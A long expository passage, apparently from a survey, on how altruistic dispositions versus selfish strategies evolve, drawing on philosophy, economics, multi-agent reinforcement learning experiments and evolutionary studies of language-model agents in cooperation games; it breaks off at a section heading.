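The objection conflates evolutionary altruism with psychological altruism, which philosophers distinguish. An act is evolutionarily altruistic if it lowers the agent's fitness, meaning its expected number of offspring, and raises someone else's. As Stich (2006) explains in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, an act is psychologically altruistic if it stems from an ultimate desire for another's well-being. A desire is ultimate if the agent wants the thing for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it only as a means to something else.

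Evolutionary altruism and psychological altruism do not imply each other. The food-sharing robots gave up points for their companions, but a network with 33 connection weights presumably has no desires. A mother who wants her child to thrive for the child's own sake is a psychological altruist, but her care usually leaves her with more descendants, so it is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense.

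The objection fails in both senses. Even when cooperators spread in the running game because they mostly meet one another, each scores less than it would have by defecting against the same partner. As for aims, how many copies a desire has left is a fact about its history and not part of what the agent desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people can tell a selfish-gene story about any trait that evolves. If that were enough to make a trait selfish, only behaviour that cannot evolve would count as altruistic.

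How an agent acquired a desire may still matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Piccinini and Schulz argued in 2019 that a desire for others' well-being keeps an egoistic "taint" if the agent acquired it through rewards to itself, though they still count it as a "non-classical" kind of altruism. For a designer, this matters in practice if the agent keeps learning from rewards, because a desire that rewards created may fade when they stop.

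### Is direct concern more reliable?

Even if selection could produce psychological altruism, it might not. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson argued in their 1998 book *Unto Others* that it probably has, at least in human parents. Parents who neglect their children risk having no grandchildren, so selection must have given parents some motive to help. It could have made them want their children to do well for the children's sake. It could also have made them hedonists, who ultimately want only pleasure and the absence of pain, and made them feel bad when their children suffer. Or it could have given them both motives.

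Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that direct concern would be less available to evolution or cost more energy. They thought it would be more reliable, for four reasons, and Stich answers each:

- A hedonist parent helps only if noticing the child's trouble causes pain, and that link can fail. Stich replies that fear depends on a similar link between noticing danger and feeling afraid, and selection used it anyway.
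- The pain must also be strong enough to outweigh other pleasures. Fear again has to meet the same requirement. Edouard Machery pointed out to Stich that altruists have a similar problem, since their concern for the child has to outweigh their other ultimate desires.
- Two motives are safer than one, just as a spacecraft is safer with a backup system. Stich answers that backups have costs, and that people have only one heart and one liver.
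- A hedonist helps because it believes that helping will make it feel better. If it helps and feels no better, it may learn to stop.

Stich considers the last argument powerful. A parent whose care depends on that belief will stop caring for the child altogether if they lose it, while a parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare doesn't need it.

He answers that the connection between helping and feeling better need not be an ordinary belief, because minds also seem to contain belief-like states that evidence hardly affects. On Noam Chomsky's account, for example, people follow grammatical rules when they speak, and holding a mistaken theory of grammar doesn't change those rules. If evolution made "I will feel bad unless I help my child" a state of this kind, a hedonist's desire to help would be as secure as an altruist's, and reliability would give the altruist no selective advantage.

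Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open whether parents are egoists. Schulz responded in 2011 with *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism*. In a later paper, *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, Stich argues that even if psychological altruism exists, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it.

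For designers, the exchange implies that direct concern has an advantage over a selfish motive for helping only if agents can learn that helping doesn't benefit them. If helping always increases the agents' own reward in the situations they meet, selection can't distinguish the two motives.

### Selection on preferences

Economists study this question more exactly with an approach that Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered in 1992, in which agents inherit preferences instead of strategies. Each agent chooses whatever best satisfies its preferences, but the number of its offspring depends only on its material payoff, which corresponds to the performance score here. An agent may therefore want something other than a high score, but that preference spreads only if the agents who have it score higher than the others.

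The outcome depends heavily on whether agents can see one another's preferences. Suppose some agents in the running game get satisfaction worth 2 points whenever both partners cooperate, and this affects their choices but not their scores. They prefer to cooperate with a cooperator (worth 5 to them, versus 4 for defecting) and to defect against a defector (worth 1, versus 0 for cooperating). The program pairs all agents at random.

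If preferences are visible, two such agents can settle on cooperating and score 3 each. When one of them meets a selfish agent, both defect and score 1. If a share *p* of the population has the new preference, these agents average 1 + 2*p* points and selfish agents average 1, so the preference spreads even though relatedness is zero.

If preferences are hidden, each agent has to treat all partners alike. When the agents with the new preference cooperate, they average 3*p* and selfish agents average 1 + 3*p*, so the new preference becomes less common. Once the agents who have it make up less than half the population, they expect too little cooperation from their partners to find cooperating worthwhile, so they defect. From then on they score the same as selfish agents, and nobody cooperates.

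Unkind preferences can also benefit an agent when others can see them. For example, someone who would angrily reject an unfair split of money may receive better offers if others know this. The advantage depends on agents displaying their preferences honestly, since mutants could fake a preference just as they can fake a handshake. Reading preferences from the genome would prevent faking, but this is hard when the genome encodes a neural network.

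### "What if everyone did this?"

With hidden preferences and random matching, earlier models had found that selection leads to self-interest. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let agents meet their own type more often than chance. They found that a mixture of selfishness and morality was stable. If an agent plays strategy *x* against a partner that plays *y*, and π is its score, its utility is

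*U*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) π(*x*, *y*) + κ π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is the agent's own score. The second is the score it would get if its partner acted the same way, so κ is the weight the agent gives to the question "what if everyone did this?" An agent with κ = 0 is purely selfish, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow.

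The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, which is the *r* of the earlier sections measured when mutants are rare. Alger and Weibull's 2012 working paper contains the proof, and the idea behind it is simple. A rare mutant that plays *x* among residents that play *y* meets its own type with probability *r* and a resident otherwise. Its average score is therefore

(1 − *r*) π(*x*, *y*) + *r* π(*x*, *x*),

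which is the utility function with *r* in place of κ. Residents with κ = *r* are already choosing the strategy that would give a rare mutant the highest score. If only one strategy does so, a mutant that behaves differently scores less than they do.

For the running game, let *x* and *y* be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so that π(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + 3*y*. The utility becomes

*U*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *x* + 3[(1 − κ)*y* + κ*x*].

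Cooperating changes the agent's utility by 3κ − 1 whatever the partner does, or by κ*B* − *C* for any benefit *B* and cost *C*. The agent therefore cooperates when κ is greater than *C*/*B*, which is one third here. Since the stable κ equals *r*, this is the same threshold as in Hamilton's rule. At *r* = 0.5, an agent with the stable preference gains half a point of utility from cooperating, even though doing so lowers its own score by 1.

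Assortment can also come from learning. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, graduates learn their business values at school and then look for a partner. If a quarter go into business with a former schoolmate and the rest choose at random, *r* is 0.25. This value would be too low for cooperation in the game in the running example.

### What the result leaves open

The stable preference outperforms only preferences that lead to different behaviour. At *r* = 0.5, agents with κ at 0.4 or 0.9 also cooperate in the running game, as does an agent that cooperates by reflex. They all score the same, so selection on this game alone cannot favour a moral preference over a habit. Alger and Weibull show that, under their conditions, selecting preferences and selecting strategies lead to the same behaviour.

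A designer could make preferences matter by varying the game. Suppose the benefit stays at 3 and *r* at 0.5, but the cost of helping varies from 0 to 3 between encounters and agents can see it. Helping then spreads only when it costs less than 1.5. An agent with κ = 0.5 helps in exactly those cases, one with κ = 0.4 refuses whenever the cost is above 1.2, and one that always helps does so even in the half of the range where the cost is above 1.5. Selection would then favour the agents whose choices follow the costs and benefits, whatever mechanism they use.

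Even a stable moral preference differs from concern for others. A conventional altruist adds some fraction of its partner's score to its own. In the running game, it makes the same choices as an agent with a moral preference of the same weight. Their choices can differ if paired cooperators each get an extra half point, as in one of the earlier variants. In that variant, with *r* at 0.3, agents with κ = 0.3 always cooperate. But altruists with a weight of 0.3 cooperate only with cooperators, so a whole population of them can get stuck defecting and scoring 1 each. A rare mutant that always cooperated would average 1.05 and spread.

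The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested to Alger and Weibull a case where the moral agent looks worse. In a certain country everyone plays the first of two strategies and scores, say, 0.5. A visitor who plays the second strategy gets 1 and gives the local partner 2, so a selfish visitor and an altruist would both play it. A visitor with κ = 1 looks for the strategy that would be best if both players used it, and so plays the first strategy 60% of the time. The local partner then averages only 1.1 instead of 2. This visitor follows a consistent rule but ignores what the partner is actually doing.

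It is also not settled that the moral preference is the stable one. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's main result and shows how to repair the result. It also shows that the result fails if agents can settle on mixed strategies or on different roles. When mixed strategies are possible, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as a regular altruist's.

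A more serious obstacle to a general disposition is that the stable weight can differ between kinds of encounter, even for the same agent. Alger and Weibull expect a person to be quite moral with family at home and quite selfish with strangers in a market. Agents that can tell relatives from strangers should likewise evolve to help only relatives. Unselfishness would extend to strangers only if assortment were high among them too, or if agents could not tell them from relatives.

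### Letting concern for others evolve

In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Grund, Waloszek and Helbing (2013) simulated the evolution of concern for others. They placed agents on 60% of the sites of a 30 by 30 grid, and each agent played a prisoner's dilemma with every agent on the eight surrounding sites. Two cooperators scored 1 each, and two defectors scored 0 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector scored 1.1 and the cooperator scored -1.

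Each agent inherited a number ρ between 0 and 1, which Grund and colleagues call its friendliness. In every period it chose the action that would maximise

(1 − ρ) × its own payoff + ρ × its partners' average payoff,

assuming that its neighbours repeated their last moves. With these payoffs, an agent with ρ below about 0.05 always defects, and one with ρ above about 0.48 always cooperates. Those in between cooperate if enough of their neighbours do.

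Each agent had a 5% chance of dying per period, and survivors' offspring replaced those that died. Parents reproduced in proportion to their own payoffs, so friendliness never directly affected reproduction. Every run began with completely selfish agents that all defected.

Selfishness persisted when offspring settled at random on the grid, but friendliness and cooperation suddenly spread after some time when offspring took the empty site closest to their parent. An agent friendly enough to cooperate unconditionally usually did badly and died without offspring. But if one appeared among neighbours willing to cooperate conditionally, it could set off a chain of cooperation within a few rounds. Its neighbours then scored well, reproduced nearby and shielded one another from defectors.

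This cascade depends on agents having preferences instead of fixed strategies. A neighbour with a ρ of 0.2 defects until cooperation spreads to it, so conditional cooperators can accumulate in the population before anyone cooperates. André and Nolfi's robot populations did not contain agents like these, which were already able to reciprocate but had not yet done so.

Mutation made the starting conditions less hostile to cooperation than they appear. Grund and colleagues designed mutation to undermine friendliness, giving each mutant an 80% chance of being less friendly than its parent, but this lowers average friendliness only when ρ is above 0.2. In a neutral control, the same rule would raise a selfish population's average friendliness to 0.2, and about half of the agents would be friendly enough to cooperate conditionally. Mutation can't explain the difference between local and random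 settlement, because it was the same in both.

The simulation also limited agents to caring about their own payoff, their partners' payoffs or a mixture of the two. The runs therefore show that concern for others can spread when relatives live close together, but not that selection would favor it over a cooperative habit or Alger and Weibull's moral preference.

### Telling a disposition from a strategy

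Psychologists face the same problem with people, who may help out of concern, for approval or to relieve their own distress. Daniel Batson and his colleagues tried to separate these motives by removing the selfish reasons to help. In one experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, students read notes from a lonely student called Janet and could volunteer to spend time with her. To produce empathy, the researchers asked some students to imagine how she felt. Empathetic students offered more time even when they believed nobody would find out if they refused.

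In another experiment, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could offer to take her place. Those who felt empathy for her tended to offer even if they were free to leave, while others mostly helped when refusing meant watching more shocks. In a later version, the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful, and even empathetic students tended to leave if they could. Their concern may still have been real, because people can care about someone and still act on a stronger desire.

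Ruling out one selfish motive leaves others possible. Students who thought they were unobserved might still have believed that God was watching. They might have helped from habit, because others had rewarded them for it before, or to follow a social norm. Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, reports Sober and Wilson's view that such experiments cannot settle the matter, because a critic can always suggest that the helper gets some private satisfaction.

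A designer can control far more than a psychologist can. The designer can run identical copies of an agent under different conditions, erase their memories and ensure that an encounter leaves no record. The table compares three agents that all help in the running game when they repeatedly meet the same reciprocating partner. The third adds half of its partner's score to its own when it chooses.

| Change to the game | Maximises its own score | Helps by habit | Gives its partner half weight |
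|---|---|---|---|
| None | helps | helps | helps |
| One unrecorded meeting with a stranger | defects | helps | helps |
| Same, but helping gives the partner nothing | defects | helps | stops |
| Same, but helping costs 2 | defects | helps | stops |
| Same, but a different action now gives the benefit | ignores it | repeats the old action | switches to it |

A designer can identify agents that help only for a return by testing each agent in a single, unobserved encounter with a stranger. This test doesn't distinguish agents that help out of concern from those that help out of habit. The habitual agents help in more of the tests, so a designer who counts only how often an agent helps would select them instead. The designer can detect concern by looking at when an agent stops helping and whether it finds new ways to help.

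These tests have to run without further selection. After Waibel and colleagues changed the credit rule, the robots shifted towards small tokens over many generations, so the shift shows how the population evolved, not what any one robot would have done. An individual robot could not have responded to the new rule, because it had no input indicating how many points a token was worth.

Stich's hedonist would be harder to detect. Suppose an agent's only ultimate aim is to avoid an internal distress signal that rises whenever its partner does badly, and no experience can change this link. It could make the same choices as the third agent in every row of the table. To tell them apart, the designer could offer each agent a switch that turns off its distress without helping its partner. An agent that cares about its partner should still help, whereas one that wants only relief should use the switch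 and leave, as Batson expected of students who merely wanted to stop feeling bad.

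## Evolving what agents want instead of what they do

In most of the experiments so far, agents inherited their behaviour. An agent can instead inherit a reward function, which scores whatever happens to it, and learn during its lifetime to act in ways that earn more reward. Evolution changes the reward function more slowly, from one generation to the next. Grund and colleagues' agents came close to this design. They inherited a degree of concern for others, but they calculated their best move instead of learning it.

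In the running game, an agent that learns from its own score plus a fraction of its partner's will learn to help if that fraction is above one third, the same threshold as for inherited preferences. But the program still selects agents on their own scores, so with random pairing, unselfish reward functions die out just as inherited cooperation did. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) makes the more general point that selection and reinforcement learning (trial-and-error learning from rewards) both lead from cooperation to defection unless some other mechanism prevents it. Evolving the reward functions that agents learn from combines the two processes but doesn't add such a mechanism.

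### Two games about apples

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) looked for such a mechanism in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, using two simulated worlds, each with five players and episodes of 1,000 steps.

In Cleanup, players earn 1 point for each apple they collect. Waste builds up in an aquifer away from the apple field, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. An episode starts with no apples and too much waste for any to grow, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the aquifer. Cleaning earns no points, and anyone can collect the apples that result.

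In Harvest, apples grow back at a rate that depends on how many other apples are nearby, and a patch that players strip bare never recovers. Each player gains by collecting apples quickly, but the group gets more over the whole episode if everyone leaves some. In both games, players can also tag one another, which they can use to punish free-riders. The tagger loses 1 point and the target loses 50.

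### A private reward based on everyone's points

Each agent had a policy network, which chose its actions, and a reward network, which gave it an added private reward. The agent learned from the sum of the two rewards:

total reward = own points + *u*, where *u* = *v* · max(0, *Wf* + *b*).

The list *f* has one number for each of the five players, starting with the agent itself. Each number is a running total of that player's points, in which older points fade by 2.5% per step. The network uses *W* and *b* to form two weighted sums of these numbers, replaces any negative sum with zero, and combines the results using the two weights in *v*. The network has only 14 adjustable numbers, which determine whether other players' success is rewarding, unpleasant or irrelevant to the agent.

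Wang and colleagues maintained a population of 50 agents and ran 500 games at a time, drawing five agents for each. The policy networks learned continually from these games. Less often, the program copied the more successful agents and made small random changes to their reward weights and learning settings. The copies kept what the originals had learned, which doesn't happen in biological evolution. The performance score was a smoothed average of points per episode. It left out the private reward, so an agent couldn't gain offspring just by having a reward network that produced high values.

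### Three ways to evolve the reward

In the first regime, each agent had its own reward network and met random partners. The second kept individual networks but grouped agents by how cooperative they had recently been. In the third, the program drew one reward network for each game from a separate population and gave it to all five players, whose policies still differed. After the game, it scored each policy on that player's own points and the reward network on the group's total.

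| Reward network | Partners | Group's return in Cleanup | Group's return in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | 0 | about 400 |
| None | similarly cooperative | same as above | same as above |
| One per agent | random | no better than without a network | moderately better |
| One per agent | similarly cooperative | very high | very high |
| One shared by the group | random | as high as with similar partners | as high as with similar partners |

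In Harvest, the group gets 400 points if everyone collects apples as fast as possible. The shared networks also did as well as an earlier system in which researchers hand-coded an aversion to inequality into the reward.

When each agent had its own reward network and was matched with random partners, the reward networks evolved to be mostly selfish, as expected from the running game. Grouping similar agents worked only when they also had reward networks. One likely reason is that agents without a private reward kept learning to pursue their own apples, and ranking agents by how much they clean has no effect if none of them clean.

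The program measured cooperativeness in Cleanup by the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in the last episode. In Harvest, it used how far the agent's return fell below the average. This is a much less reliable sign, because an agent that was bad at finding apples, or that others had tagged, would also count as cooperative.

The shared reward network needed no such measure because all five players in a game had the same one. Its relatedness to the other players' networks was therefore 1, even though the program matched the policies at random. Unselfish reward networks could spread in the same way as cooperators in teams of identical agents.

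This suggests that sharing the network mattered more than scoring it by the group's total. If players with different reward networks had each been scored by the group's total, the signal for selection would have been as weak as in mixed teams under team selection. Wang and colleagues didn't test that combination, so their experiment can't separate the two effects.

They also suggest that a private reward helps agents learn about delayed harm. Eating the last apple in a patch brings an immediate reward, while the loss to the group comes later. Because evolution selects over many episodes, it can account for that loss and produce a private reward that discourages the act when it happens. *OpenSocialJax* (2026), which tests language models in open-ended versions of both games, shows a similar difficulty. With nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as trials went on. The agents saw only their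 own apple rewards, so they may have attributed those rewards to harvesting and overlooked the cleaning that made it possible.

### What the evolved reward networks valued

In the best reward networks for Cleanup, one of the two output weights was close to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents only needed to feel rewarded when other players were. The weights on the individual players' points were positive but otherwise arbitrary, probably because agents were matched at random and gained little from weighting one companion differently from another. The private reward was therefore roughly a weighted sum of everyone's recent points, including the agent's own.

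In Harvest, both output weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents needed a more complicated reward to keep others from taking too many apples. They based this interpretation on the weights and did not report testing how changing one player's points affected the others' behaviour.

In another version, the reward network received the points each player expected to earn soon instead of the points each had recently earned. This version generally did worse and was less stable, probably because the private reward was of little use until agents had learned to make good predictions. In Harvest, it also led to more tagging and a less equal distribution of apples.

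### When a group total rewards exploitation

Selecting for a high group total favours unselfishness only if exploitation lowers the total. In the running game it does, since two cooperators score 6 between them, while a cooperator and a defector score 4. But in a two-player version of Harvest described in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), where players could stun each other, the average scores per step were:

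| Behaviour | Scores | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both show restraint | 0.3 each | 0.60 |
| One stuns the other and takes the apples | 0.9 and −0.01 | 0.89 |
| Both stun and take the apples | 0.06 each | 0.12 |

In this game, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a player always does better by exploiting its partner. But selecting pairs by their total payoff would also favour exploitation over mutual restraint. Agents in larger games have found similar solutions. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on Harvest in which learning agents eventually preserved the apples by using a beam to remove rivals from the game temporarily. Someone who looked only at the size of the harvest could mistake this for restraint.

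Exploitation was less likely to raise the total in Wang and colleagues' games, because every tag lowered the group's total by 51 points. But the total doesn't depend on who does the work. Returns in Cleanup were generally less equal than in Harvest, even when the group did well. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), in which language models write and revise the players' programs, compares total output with the worst-off agent's result as criteria for the outer loop. The second criterion puts pressure on the system to spread the burden of cooperating.

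### Writing relatedness into the reward

Instead of waiting for evolution to find a reward function, a designer can write one that already counts the success of relatives. Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek (2020), in *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this partly because running learning inside evolution takes so much computation. At each step, an agent's reward is the sum of its genetic similarity to every living agent, including itself:

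*rᵢ* = Σⱼ *k*(*gᵢ*, *gⱼ*),

where *k* is the fraction of positions at which genomes *gᵢ* and *gⱼ* have the same gene. An agent with one living clone and one living relative that shares half its genes gets 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. When it dies, it receives a final reward for the copies of its genes that will be alive afterwards, with later steps counting less. The program estimates this amount from the rewards that the agent's surviving relatives expect.

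Abrantes and colleagues first tested the reward in a grid world with five families of clones. Agents had to eat to survive, and could reproduce or attack their neighbours. An agent that killed another got half of its victim's stored food. Genes determined who counted as family, not how agents behaved, and did not mutate, so all changes in behaviour came from learning.

The agents went through four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. Then they began to reproduce, and violence within families rose because relatives met more often. In the third stage, they learned to recognise and spare family members, using an input that showed kinship. Finally, old agents that could no longer reproduce let younger relatives kill and eat them. The average lifespan fell, but the population grew.

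To check whether this cannibalism helped, Abrantes and colleagues blocked attacks within one family. The family ended up smaller than when its members could eat each other. When they ran the same test before the fourth stage, blocking attacks made the family larger. The old agents' sacrifice fits the reward well, but the reward measures copies of genes, not how well relatives live.

Abrantes and colleagues also compared their method with CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that adjusts a probability distribution over network weights. Families that learned from the kinship reward formed larger populations than families evolved with CMA-ES, and quickly drove them to extinction when the two shared a world. But CMA-ES wasn't designed for tasks in which opponents also change, so the comparison doesn't show that learning would outperform every evolutionary method.

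In a second world, agents had 32 genes and inherited half from each parent, which allowed 33 degrees of similarity. Agents became better at keeping the founders' genes alive and seemed to find mates by gathering in one part of the map. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) do not think these results clearly show new social behaviour beyond what fixed teams could produce.

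### Similarity is not the same as relatedness

Rosseau and colleagues used a simpler reward for learning agents that played prisoner's dilemmas. An agent received its own payoff plus each partner's payoff multiplied by their genetic similarity *h*:

*rᵢ*\* = *rᵢ* + Σⱼ *h*(*gᵢ*, *gⱼ*) *rⱼ*, for all *j* other than *i*.

This makes the agent a conventional altruist that cares about each partner to a different degree. If two agents share three of their four genes, helping in the running game raises the helper's reward by −1 + ¾ × 3 = 1.25, so helping becomes the better choice.

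In one experiment, 64 agents represented every possible genome of six genes with two variants each. They could tell their opponents apart but couldn't see one another's genes or remember past moves. After learning, they cooperated with opponents for whom *h* was greater than *c*/*b*. When Rosseau and colleagues removed the opponents' payoffs from the reward, all the agents defected.

The results match Hamilton's rule, but they aren't an independent test of it. With this reward, cooperating is the better choice exactly when *hb* > *c*, so the experiment confirms only that the agents learned to maximise their reward.

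The similarity *h* also differs from the relatedness in Hamilton's rule. With two equally common variants per gene, two random agents share half their genes, so *h* is 0.5, but their relatedness is zero. In the running game, an agent with this reward would learn to help 42 of the 64 agents (counting itself), including those that resemble it no more than chance would predict. Selection on the agents' own scores would not favour helping such partners.

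Competition for resources might reduce this problem. Rosseau and colleagues expect agents to cooperate with anyone who shares some of their genes while food is plentiful, but to favour closer relatives when food is scarce. They propose testing this in Neural MMO, a multiplayer survival game. They are particularly interested in an agent that shares 60% of its genes with each of two others that share only 20% with each other. The first agent might mediate between its two relatives, or join one of them against the other.

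In a second experiment, agents couldn't tell opponents apart but were more likely to have neighbours with the same genome. Cooperation increased as connections between different communities became rarer and as the benefit of helping grew. The inclusive reward again led to more cooperation than individual rewards.

A designer's formula can define similarity between agents without using genes. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines it by the agents' tasks and goals, and measures costs and benefits by their productivity. Agents can also evolve to help relatives without a designer's formula. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) reports that agents in a continuously running world evolved to feed their kin.

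### Caring about rewards that agents can't see

Wang and colleagues gave the reward networks exact information about every player's points. They acknowledge that real agents rarely have this and suggest replacing it with noisy signals, such as smiles and frowns, which would also allow deception.

A more recent experiment, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), removes the need for agents to see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then applies this model to other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. A social preference, such as an aversion to inequality, uses these estimates instead of the actual rewards.

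The method produced cooperation in versions of Cleanup and Harvest, and in a game where some agents had to pull a lever at a loss to themselves so that others could leave. In Cleanup and the lever game, the best agents did as well as those that saw the true rewards. In Harvest, agents that saw the true rewards produced more in total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

In the main experiments, every agent received the same reward for the same event, so an agent's model of itself was also a good model of others. If agents want different things, the method estimates how much the observer would have liked the other's situation. The method also needs access to the other agents' observations and actions during training.

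Mohamed and colleagues wrote the social preferences by hand, and *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) also uses handwritten altruism and fairness rewards. These systems show that agents with such preferences can learn to cooperate, but not that selection would produce the preferences.

### Would the concern carry over to new situations?

Wang and colleagues' shared networks come closer to an unselfish disposition than inherited habits do, because the agents found others' success itself rewarding. If cleaning began to require a different action, agents still learning from the private reward could discover it. Changing the required action would be a good version of the earlier test for concern, but the test would have to allow time for learning, because an agent whose policy no longer changed might repeat the old action.

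Because policies and reward networks were paired at random, each reward network had to work with many different policies. But all players in a game had the same reward network, so they never played with a selfish partner. Wang and colleagues did not report testing the trained agents with outside partners or moving a reward network from one game to the other. The different weights in Cleanup and Harvest also suggest that evolution produced preferences suited to each game rather than a general concern for others.

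*Value Internalization* (2024) includes a limited transfer test, although its agent learned the reward instead of inheriting it. A caregiver rewarded the agent whenever another player reached a goal, and the agent could help by moving a boulder out of the way. The agent continued to help in new layouts when it had an internal module trained on this reward. Every layout required moving a boulder, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would find another way to help.

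### Social rewards without a group score

Reward functions can also evolve without a designer scoring groups. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) simulated a world with up to 450 prey and 50 predators. Each agent inherited four reward weights: for eating, for moving, for having prey nearby, and for having predators nearby. It learned its behaviour from scratch. Agents with enough energy were likely to reproduce, and those that ran out died.

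In most runs under the standard conditions, prey evolved to find other prey rewarding and so gathered in groups. In one run, the population split into a lineage that relied on grouping and a more solitary one that turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually became more numerous. Prey evolved stronger social rewards when predators could catch them more easily, and more of them avoided one another when food was scarcer.

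These rewards depended only on how close the other prey were, not on how well those prey were doing. Prey in this simulation could benefit from company without helping anyone, so a positive social reward is not evidence of concern for others.

An evolved reward can attract agents to something harmful. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with pits that drained energy, a positive reward for being near the pits evolved in all five runs they analysed. They suspect this happened because food tended to accumulate around the pits.

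## Selection among language model agents

Most of the agents described so far began with random genomes or learned everything from scratch. An agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text, starts with a great deal of information from that text, including how people usually play the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers who evolve such agents generally leave the model unchanged and evolve something that steers its behavior.

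For language model agents, the genome can be a sentence describing the agent's personality, a strategy in plain words, a general instruction such as "be selfish", or the choice of model. A language model usually mutates sentences and strategies by rewriting the parent's text, and selection works as before.

The bit flips in the robot experiments did not depend on what a gene did, but a language model's rewrites depend on what the text means. If the model tends to make every strategy a little more generous, cooperation can rise over the generations even when generous agents score no higher than the rest. Agents may also cooperate from the start because of the model's training. Cooperation can therefore come from selection, biased rewriting or training, and some experiments separate these causes much better than others.

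### Personality descriptions as genes

Suzuki and Arita's *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2024) gave each agent a single gene, a short English sentence about its personality. Their 2023 preprint describes ten runs, each with 30 agents and 1,000 generations. Agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which helping lowered an agent's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 4.

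The program gave Llama 2, a fairly small model, a written description of an agent's personality and asked what someone with that personality would do after each of the 16 possible histories of the last two rounds. The agent then played according to the stored answers. Agents reproduced in proportion to their average scores. In 5% of offspring, Llama 2 rephrased the personality description to be more cooperative or more selfish. For example, "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals" became "Collaborative spirit with occasional self-interest peeking through."

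In the run that Suzuki and Arita describe in most detail, cooperation stayed near 20% for about 300 generations, later climbed above 70%, fell to around 10% and then rose again. Agents with very different personalities could do well. Those with the word "thrill-seeker" in their gene exploited their partner in 71% of rounds and averaged 4.0 points, while those with "propensity", mostly from the phrase "propensity for selflessness", averaged 3.7 by cooperating with each other.

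A constant bias in the rewriting would not by itself cause such swings, but in a population of 30, chance could. Suzuki and Arita did not report a neutral control, in which the model would rewrite sentences but parents would reproduce regardless of score. Without one, it is hard to say how much selection contributed to the high levels of cooperation.

As with evolved preferences, selection can't distinguish a sentence about kindness from one about long-term profit if both lead to the same 16 answers.

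### Handing down strategies in a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, let agents write their own strategies and pass them on. Twelve agents started with 10 units of a resource each. In every round they formed pairs, and one member of each pair chose what share of its resources to donate. The recipient got twice the amount donated. Roles alternated over 12 rounds, and no two agents met twice, so cooperation had to rely on reputation. Donors saw what the recipient had donated in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had donated in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

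The six agents with the most resources survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote a modified version for itself. Vallinder and Hughes repeated this for ten generations, and ran the experiment five times with each of three then-current models.

| Model | Average resources over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | rose | +4.35% |
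| Gemini 1.5 Flash | changed little | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | fell | −1.65% |

The resource totals exaggerate differences in generosity because donations compound. The final average would be about 390 units if every agent always donated half its resources, and 30,720 if every agent always donated everything. Even a rise in the share donated from 44% to 54% would more than double the total.

Claude's success also varied. Cooperation grew in three runs, where first-generation donations averaged 50%, 53% and 54%, and failed in the two that started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation needs a minimum level of initial generosity. The results fit this explanation, but even if initial generosity had no effect, there would be a one in ten chance that the two failed runs had the lowest starting donations.

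The Price equation can divide the change in average donations between selection and rewriting. Suppose the 12 agents donate 50% on average, the six survivors 52%, and the six newcomers 56%. The next generation averages 54%. Selection accounts for 2 points of the rise, because the survivors donated more than the group they came from. Rewriting accounts for the other 2, because the newcomers donated more than the survivors they learned from.

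In the best Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, which is not much better than chance. In the best GPT-4o run, it did so in only two. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. They say that biased rewriting could explain this and propose testing old and new strategies against a fixed set of partners. Such a test is necessary because an agent's donations depend on its partners as well as its strategy.

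The rewriting also depended on selection. Newcomers saw the survivors' scores, so they could copy the most successful strategy instead of varying one at random, and all agents knew that the best-performing half would survive.

Later strategies were more elaborate. One Claude agent in the tenth generation used a weighted average of three earlier donations, a special rule for misers, and extra generosity in the final 14% of rounds. The extra generosity never took effect, because agents didn't know how many rounds there were.

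In another version, donors could punish recipients by spending some of their own resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. Claude agents ended up richer, but they punished in only about one encounter in 1,700. Either the possibility of punishment changed their strategies, or these runs went better by chance.

### Selection with exact copying

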